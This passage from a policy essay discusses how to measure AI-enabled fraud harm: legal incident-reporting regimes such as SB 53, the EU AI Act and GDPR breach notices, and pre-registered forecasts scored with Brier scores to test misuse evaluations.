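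*California SB 53* (2025) also includes a version of the baseline argument, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Researchers will have limited access to the reports because they are exempt from the state's public records law, but the state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

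The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Most phishing does far less harm than this. The duty also applies mainly to companies that supply AI, which may never hear about a fraud committed with their model. The notices that organisations must already send to regulators after many personal data breaches under the GDPR would be a more useful source. They cover breaches with and without AI, so adding a question about AI would let researchers calculate the share of notified breaches reported as involving it.

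### Forecasts registered before the data arrive

Evaluators who predict harm from test scores could publish dated forecasts and a fixed scoring method before the results are known. The biology trial did something similar by collecting forecasts of how many novices would succeed. Without a published forecast, an evaluator can adjust a model until it fits the latest crime figures and then present the fit as a successful prediction.

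For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one evaluator gives an 80% chance that the FBI will report more than $3.5 billion in business email compromise losses for 2026, and another gives a 20% chance. If the reported losses are lower, the first evaluator scores 0.64 and the second scores 0.04. An evaluator could score well on one question by luck, so evaluators should register forecasts for many questions.

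Evaluators can also register ranges. If their 90% intervals are well calibrated, about 18 out of 20 should contain the result, and if the questions are also independent, there is only about a 1% chance that 14 or fewer will. Evaluators should also have to beat a simple forecast, such as last year's losses plus the average recent change. A complicated model that can't beat that forecast adds little to predictions of total losses, however plausible its steps look.

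Forecasts of narrower outcomes would test the evaluations more directly. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute developed with law enforcement. They measure whether models are more useful than a web search for carrying out romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and stealing identities. An evaluator could use a new model's scores to predict how its emails will perform against human-written ones in the next workplace experiment, or how often investigators will find that AI was used in cases of executive impersonation. If the predictions repeatedly failed, developers would have good reason to give those scores less weight.

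A forecast can also change the outcome. If evaluators predict serious harm, the developer may add safeguards that prevent it, and the forecast will look wrong. Evaluators can partly avoid this by registering separate predictions for a release with safeguards, a release without them, and no release, then scoring only the prediction for the option the developer chooses.
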